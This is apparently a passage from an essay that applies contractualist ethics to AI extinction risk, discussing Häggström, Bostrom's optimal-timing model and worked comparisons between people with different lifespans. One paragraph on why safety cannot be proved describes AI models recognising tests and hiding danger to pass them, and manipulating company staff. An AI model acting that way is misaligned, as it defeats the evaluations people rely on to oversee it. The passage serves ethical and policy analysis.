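Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages and accepts that others may dispute this. But the lack of proof of the danger should not be enough to settle the dispute in their favor. Häggström thinks developers must show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small, and that they have so far failed to do so.

People have gone ahead without such a demonstration before. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists examined whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but ended their report by calling for further work. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people who ordered the test did not know that. Häggström finds a similar caveat in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model probably could not copy itself and gather resources on its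 own, and released it despite saying that more research was needed.

Häggström does not say how small the risk has to be. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction probability a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development, and gives his own as 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. For a contractualist, the acceptable level depends on the strongest complaint against stopping, not on anyone's Faust parameter.

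### Asking eight billion people

If developers cannot show that the risk is small, they might ask people to accept it. Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to explain why a patient's right to refuse treatment does not work for large projects that affect many people. Almost no such project would go ahead if everyone affected could veto it. Without a veto, some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent.

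Häggström concludes that developers need democratic consent from the whole population. This is a demanding condition, since it would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Even then, a majority vote would leave a frightened minority exposed to the risk, and for a contractualist the vote would not cancel their complaints. A vote can still matter, because people have reason to want some say in a decision that might kill them.

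In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) look for a middle way between the individual veto and majority rule. One of their proposals lets each minority block a number of options in proportion to its size. Suppose there are ten plans for AI, from a complete halt to an unrestricted race. If a quarter of voters rank the same two plans last and find both unacceptable, they can block both, but one person among eight billion can't block any.

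This protection depends on having several options. If voters can choose only between building and stopping, a group needs more than half the votes to block either one, and the minority is no better off than under majority rule. A cautious minority would therefore do better if voters could also consider intermediate plans, such as continuing only under outside supervision. Voters would still be choosing among plans rather than probabilities, and to choose sensibly they would need an estimate of the risk under each plan.

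### Vetoes, impossible proofs and the cost of waiting

If Häggström's burden of proof requires developers to convince everyone, one person who is certain that AI will cause extinction could stop them forever. The requirement must therefore be to convince people who respond to evidence, and anyone still unconvinced then needs to point to a gap in the case for safety.

A second objection is that safety may be impossible to prove. Häggström makes much of the argument for this. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet in use. A clever enough model might behave well because it recognises a test, so developers would have to trust the model before they could trust the results. Testing also means running the model inside the company, where a manipulative one might already influence the staff.

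In the earlier example of a safety test, a pass lowered the risk from 10 to about 2.4 percent. But if systems built by a fatal method are good at hiding the danger, they might set off the alarm only 10 percent of the time, as often as harmless ones do. A pass would then be no evidence of safety, and the risk would stay at 10 percent.

Häggström infers that developers should stop until they have better methods. A critic will object that this turns the burden of proof into a permanent ban. Both have a point. Requiring certainty would rule out every new drug and aircraft, but a developer that cannot provide certainty can still provide evidence, such as a test that catches models deliberately made dangerous, even when they try to pass it. The stronger the evidence, the more it should lower the probability estimate. If no available evidence would lower it, people's complaints stay just as strong,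 and the developer cannot weaken them by pointing out how hard the problem is.

People harmed by delay can also appeal to precaution. A patient might say that until someone proves AI will not cure their disease, we should assume it will. Buchak notes a similar criticism of strong precautionary principles, which require serious measures against any grave harm we cannot rule out. Even precautionary policies carry some risk of harm, so a principle that considered only one kind of harm would be unfair to people who suffer the others.

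A contractualist also cannot simply weigh each complaint by the estimate that makes it strongest. Suppose one expert puts the risk of extinction at 25 percent and the chance of a cure at 10 percent, while another puts them at 0.38 percent and 60 percent. Using 25 percent for the exposed person's complaint and 60 percent for the patient's would combine estimates that neither expert holds together. If pessimism about AI comes partly from doubt that people will be able to direct it, the same doubt should lower the estimated chance of a cure.

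### Testing the rules themselves

A rule for choosing estimates is a principle, so Scanlon's test applies to it too. The standpoints that matter most are those of someone exposed to the risk and someone who loses if AI is delayed, such as a patient whom AI might save. The patient is also exposed to the risk, and a healthy person may one day be a patient, so many people have reason to care about errors in either direction. None of the philosophers discussed above compares the following five rules, but their arguments bear on each.

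| Whose estimate sets the discount | Main objection from someone exposed | Main objection from someone who loses by delay |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's, based on its own evidence | The developer profits from a low figure and controls the investigation | An overcautious developer could withhold a cure, and outsiders could not check its reasons |
| The experts' pooled estimate | Whoever chooses the experts and formula can lower it, and averaging can hide a specific danger | Whoever chooses the experts and formula can raise it |
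| The highest reasonable estimate | Few, apart from lost benefits | One alarmed expert can outweigh all the others |
| The lowest reasonable estimate | One confident expert can outweigh all the others | Few, apart from the added danger |
| The result of a fair public procedure | A majority that wants the benefits might push it down | It takes time, and patients die while they wait |

The lowest and highest estimates look equally unfair at first. If the evidence supports 12.7 percent, using 0.38 percent takes about 1.23 from the exposed person's complaint, and using 25 percent adds about 1.23 to it. The low estimate could wrongly allow a project, and the high estimate could wrongly stop one. A contractualist cannot favour the exposed person just because extinction would kill more people. Delay is also only partly reversible, because development can restart but this does not help patients who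 have already died.

The exposed person's objection to the lowest estimate is nevertheless the strongest in the table, because that rule discourages investigation. A developer would need only one respectable optimist and would gain nothing by investigating further, since bad news could only hurt it. The rule would permit the shipowner to avoid inspecting his ship. Using the highest estimate instead would give a developer a reason to investigate, because good evidence can show that the most alarming figures are no longer reasonable. The lowest estimate also makes it easier to impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it, and the hiking example suggests that many of us find imposing such a risk harder to justify than failing to provide a benefit.

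However, if the highest estimate is always used, the patient has an objection nearly as strong, because they could die as a result of relying on an estimate that almost every informed person thinks is too high. The objection is weaker if the high estimate is only a starting point and the developer has a real opportunity to bring it down. Treating the estimate this way is a more defensible version of Häggström's burden of proof. Developers bear the burden because they create the risk and have the best access to the evidence, and they must provide evidence in proportion to what they want to do.

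Any acceptable rule should count the developer's evidence, because outsiders may have no other way to learn what its systems do, but this is not a reason to count the developer's own conclusion. The two sides' objections to pooling expert estimates are closer in strength, since a bad choice of experts could harm either side, and they are largely objections to whoever chooses the experts.

A fair public procedure could answer many of them. An independent body could obtain the developers' evidence, choose experts with different backgrounds, hear from people on both sides and publish its estimate with reasons. It would have to revise the estimate when new evidence arrived, and work to a deadline, because some patients will die because of delay. It should also keep the estimate separate from the decision. Voters may decide whether a 5 percent risk is worth taking, but they cannot set the 5 percent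 figure by vote.

Even a good procedure can give the wrong answer, so its result is only evidence of how strong a complaint is, as expert opinion is. The procedure's advantage is that neither the exposed person nor the patient can say in advance that someone designed it to disregard them.

### What makes an estimate reasonable enough to count

Any rule that uses a range needs a test for whose estimates to include, and a high reputation is not enough to pass it. The estimate has to be of how likely people now alive are to die if building continues, so a figure for disempowerment, or for extinction in the next thousand years, needs adjusting first. The person who gives the estimate should also be able to explain it in terms that others can assess, as the accessibility test requires. "I have a bad feeling about this" does not meet that requirement, and neither does "people have always worried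 about new technology", unless someone explains why the earlier worries are a good guide to this one.

A reasonable estimate also responds to evidence on both sides. Someone who says 90 percent should be able to explain why existing safeguards will probably fail and what result would lower the figure, and someone who says 0.1 percent should be able to explain just as specifically why humanity would survive its mistakes and what would raise it. Estimates of exactly zero or 100 percent are unreasonable because no evidence could change them, and nobody knows enough about future AI systems to justify such certainty. An estimate near either extreme can be reasonable if the arguments for it are good enough.

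Because these conditions concern only the reasoning behind an estimate, careful people could meet all of them and still give anything from 1 to 30 percent, which would put the weight of a healthy person's complaint between 0.1 and 3. If the strongest complaint against stopping has a weight of 4, building is permissible on every estimate in that range, and if it has a weight of 0.05, building is impermissible on all of them. People still have to settle whose estimate is right only if the weight of that complaint is between 0.1 and 3.

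## When the choice of estimate changes the verdict

Even a strong complaint about extinction does not settle whether people should keep building very powerful AI, because a contractualist must also consider the people who would lose if building stopped. A woman with a fatal disease can object to stopping because AI might have found a cure in time. A contractualist must discount her complaint too, because AI might not find a cure, the cure might reach her too late, or ordinary research might find it anyway. These probabilities are just as disputed as the probability of extinction.

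We can compare these complaints using each person's break-even probability, the extinction probability at which building and not building AI are equally good for that person. A person has a complaint against stopping if the probability of extinction is below their break-even probability, and against building if it is above.

### Bostrom's case against a long delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to launch AI that far surpasses human abilities, counting only the interests of people now alive. Like the ex ante view, the calculation starts from people's prospects under each option, but it is not contractualist because it averages over the population. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a medical revolution nearly everyone now alive will die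 within decades.

The simplest version assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and *p* is the probability that a launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

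(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any *p* below about 97 percent. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the limit falls to 33 percent if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, and to 67 percent if it also makes life twice as good.

In other versions of the model, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts it by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and they would have had an 80 percent chance of surviving the launch, so waiting also lowers the average chance of survival by about 2 points. The two effects nearly cancel out, and the optimal delay in the model is only about eight months. The optimal delay is zero if the risk starts at 5 percent and more than nine years if it starts at 50 percent. The same formula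 gives a wait of nearly three years for a starting risk of 25 percent.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once a nearly finished system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many versions of the model, the best course is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Bostrom adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

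### Objections to the calculation

The surgery comparison leaves out the patient's decision. Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent. This is a serious omission, because nobody could opt out of a launch the way a patient can refuse an operation. Häggström also claims that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, but this is a guess about public opinion.

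Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, raised a related objection in comments on the LessWrong forum about *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. He argued that people want things that a count of healthy years misses, such as happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that the paper examines one element of a plausible moral view, and that he would not endorse that element as the whole of morality.

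Another reader reran the model assuming that people care somewhat about future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, people now alive do best if the launch is in eight months, which gives them 1,120 expected years. If they would give up a tenth of those years for later generations, they could wait 11 years, when the risk would be about 6 percent. A contractualist can count a living person's wish that humanity continue, though perhaps not complaints from people who will never exist.

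The 97 percent limit also depends on counting every extra year equally. Missing a thousand years that no one has ever had seems a weaker complaint, year for year, than losing the 40 years one could expect. If only the first 20 extra years counted, the limit would again be 33 percent. Bostrom tests several milder versions, in which extra years gradually lose value, and finds that they lengthen the recommended delays without changing the overall pattern.

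Another criticism in the comments is that the main calculations ignore the chance that ordinary medical research will greatly extend life. Bostrom treats this as a variation on them and accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would make it reasonable to wait longer. For a contractualist, a person who loses by delay can complain only about what AI would have added to the medicine they would get anyway.

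### Two people with different amounts of life left

The choice of estimate can matter when the benefit is much smaller, as in this invented example. Suppose AI will either kill everyone at once or add two years to everyone's life. Stopping AI forfeits those two years. Without AI, Tom has 40 years left and Ruth has 10.

Building gives Tom a (1 − *p*) chance of 42 years, and stopping gives him 40. He breaks even when

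(1 − *p*) × 42 = 40, so *p* = 2/42, or about 4.8 percent.

Ruth compares a (1 − *p*) chance of 12 years with a certain 10 years, so she breaks even when *p* = 2/12, or about 16.7 percent. She can accept a higher risk than Tom because she would gain as many years as he would from success but has fewer to lose.

If the risk is between 4.8 and 16.7 percent, their interests conflict. Tom's complaint against building is the number of years he expects to lose by it:

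40 − (1 − *p*) × 42 = 42*p* − 2.

Ruth's complaint against stopping is the number of years she expects to lose by that:

(1 − *p*) × 12 − 10 = 2 − 12*p*.

As the risk rises, Tom's complaint grows and Ruth's shrinks. They are equal when 42*p* − 2 = 2 − 12*p*, so *p* is about 7.4 percent. Below that figure Ruth's complaint is stronger and a contractualist should permit building, but above it Tom's is stronger and building is wrong.

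Three of the survey medians fall on different parts of this scale. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is for extinction alone. The AI researchers' 5 percent and the summit attendees' 25 percent also include permanent disempowerment, so using them as probabilities of death probably overstates how likely those groups think death is.

| Extinction probability | Effect of building on Tom | Effect of building on Ruth | Verdict |
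|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Gains 1.84 years | Gains 1.95 years | Build |
| 5% | Loses 0.10 years | Gains 1.40 years | Build |
| 25% | Loses 8.50 years | Loses 1.00 year | Stop |

Superforecasters and AI researchers would not need to settle their disagreement before acting, because both medians permit building. The disagreement between the researchers and the summit attendees does affect the verdict, as does the share of the attendees' 25 percent that is extinction. If that share is less than about 30 percent, the probability of extinction falls below 7.4 percent and the verdict changes to permit building, unless the survivors of disempowerment would have strong complaints of their own.

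The method of combining estimates can also make no difference to the verdict. The four experts' estimates pool to 8.9, 14 or 29.5 percent, depending on the formula, and all three results are above the 7.4 percent at which the complaints are equal. If AI added three years instead of two, the complaints would be equal at about 10.7 percent, and the verdict would depend on the formula.

At 5 percent, the verdict also depends on who else is affected. Suppose a child has 80 years left, and a patient is about to die but would live two more years with AI. The child's complaint against building is 82*p* − 2, and the patient's complaint against stopping is 2 − 2*p*. These are equal at about 4.8 percent, so a 5 percent risk is now just high enough to make building wrong. A contractualist therefore has to look for the people with the most to lose on each side rather than rely on typical cases.

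The number of people on each side makes no difference if complaints may not be added together. Suppose everyone is in either Tom's position or Ruth's, with a million people in Tom's for every one in Ruth's. If the risk of extinction is 5 percent, building AI costs each of the million about five weeks of expected life and gives the one nearly a year and a half. A utilitarian who counts years of life would not build it, while a contractualist would, for the sake of the few who have little time left.

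### How much depends on the size of the benefit

If AI adds *b* years to each life, a person with *L* years left breaks even when the probability of extinction is *b*/(*L* + *b*). Tom's and Ruth's complaints are equal at *b*/(25 + *b*), where 25 is the average of their remaining years. The table applies these formulas to benefits from one month to the 1,360 extra years in Bostrom's simplest model.

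| Years added | Tom breaks even | Ruth breaks even | Complaints are equal | Verdict at 0.38% | Verdict at 5% | Verdict at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| 6 months | 1.2% | 4.8% | 2.0% | Build | Stop | Stop |
| 2 years | 4.8% | 16.7% | 7.4% | Build | Build | Stop |
| 20 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 44.4% | Build | Build | Build |
| 1,360 years | 97.1% | 99.3% | 98.2% | Build | Build | Build |

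Under all three estimates, contractualism forbids building if the benefit is less than about five weeks and permits it if the benefit is more than about eight years and four months. In those cases, people who disagree about the risk by a factor of more than sixty can still agree on what to do. Between the two figures, the verdict depends on whose estimate a contractualist uses.

This moves much of the dispute from the probability of extinction to the size of the benefit, which is not much easier to estimate. Suppose AI either adds 20 years to everyone's life or adds nothing. One expert puts the risk of extinction at 25 percent and the chance of the 20 years, if humanity survives, at 10 percent. The expected benefit is then 2 years, and the complaints are equal when the risk of extinction is 7.4 percent. The expert's estimate is above that, so building is wrong. A second expert puts the risk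 at 0.38 percent and the chance of the benefit at 60 percent. The expected benefit is now 12 years, and building is permissible because the risk is below the roughly 32 percent at which the complaints are equal.

Mixing the two experts' estimates would also be a mistake here. Combining the first expert's 25 percent risk with the second's 60 percent chance of the benefit would imply that building is permissible, since 25 is less than 32. But the first expert thinks building is wrong, and the second permits it only because they think the risk is so small.

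### Gains and losses that years of life leave out

People may accept a risk for something other than a longer life. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson set his Faust parameter at up to 2 percent, on the condition that everyone would learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. For someone with 40 years left, accepting a 2 percent risk of immediate death in exchange for those answers means giving up 0.8 expected years of life, or about ten months.

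The Faust parameter is a limit on acceptable risk, not an estimate of the risk. Some readers confused the two, and in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* Aaronson explained the difference. He then gave a separate estimate, also about 2 percent, of the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

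At a 2 percent risk, a person with 40 years left who cares little about physics or mathematics would lose 0.8 expected years and gain almost nothing. A contractualist would count curiosity as a reason against stopping, since many people have it, but would probably not give it as much weight as a patient's need for a cure.

People also lose more in an extinction than their remaining years. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that people who care about others can partly make up for their own death by having children, but that this doesn't protect them against extinction. Someone who dies at 80 can expect family, friends and unfinished work to outlast them, but in an extinction these end too.

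A contractualist can add these losses to each person's complaint. Suppose Tom and Ruth regard them as equivalent to losing another 20 years. Tom's complaint against building becomes 62*p* − 2, and Ruth's complaint against stopping becomes 2 − 32*p*. At 5 percent, his complaint is 1.1 and hers is 0.4, so building is now wrong. The verdict at 5 percent changes once the added losses are equivalent to more than 13 years. One of Bostrom's readers argued that AI might leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude, which could give them stronger complaints than death would.

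Ruth's and Tom's years may not deserve equal weight either. Ruth is worse off in having less time left, but Tom may have had less life so far. Bostrom considers a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, and only one dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less. He also rejects the view that years after about 70 add little, because superintelligence might restore old people's health, and many old people already value their lives highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

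This disagreement has a limited effect on the verdict. The two complaints are equal at 9.1 percent if Ruth's counts double and at 6.3 percent if Tom's does. Neither change affects the verdict at 0.38, 5 or 25 percent.

### Waiting until the risk is lower

People can also build later, after more safety research. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier attempt to calculate how long to wait, found that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept, and that people who care about their own survival should accept even more. Contractualism relies on individuals' reasons, so it may also give some support to building sooner. But individuals also gain from a delay that makes them safer.

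Suppose waiting halves the risk but reduces everyone's two-year benefit by six months. For simplicity, this example leaves out the extra time people would live before a later disaster. The table shows how many years Tom and Ruth can then expect.

| Extinction probability if people build now | Build now | Wait, then build | Stop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Tom 41.8, Ruth 12.0 | Tom 41.4, Ruth 11.5 | Tom 40, Ruth 10 | Build now |
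| 5% | Tom 39.9, Ruth 11.4 | Tom 40.5, Ruth 11.2 | Tom 40, Ruth 10 | Wait |
| 25% | Tom 31.5, Ruth 9.0 | Tom 36.3, Ruth 10.1 | Tom 40, Ruth 10 | Stop |

At 5 percent, Tom would lose about 0.6 years if people built now instead of waiting, and Ruth would lose only about 0.2 years if they waited. Both also do better by waiting than by stopping. Each of the three estimates now leads to a different verdict. The choice between 0.38 and 5 percent made no difference when the only options were building and stopping, but it now determines whether people should wait.

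Waiting is useful only if it lowers the risk enough. At a 5 percent risk, both Tom and Ruth would do better by building now if waiting cut the risk by a tenth instead of a half. Bostrom also says a pause could make matters worse by driving the work into secret or military programmes, or by letting computing power build up so that progress is dangerously sudden when the pause ends. A contractualist who compares options must therefore estimate the risk under each one, and experts who agree about the danger of building now may still disagree about how much a pause would help.

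Another option is to build only specialised medical AI. Bostrom accepts that such systems might produce effective anti-ageing treatments without the full deployment of more general ones. If they could give Ruth her two years at very little risk, she would have almost no complaint against stopping other AI development. Otherwise, a long pause would still affect her and Tom differently. Tom would probably be alive after fifteen years to receive whatever AI could offer, but Ruth would have died five years earlier.
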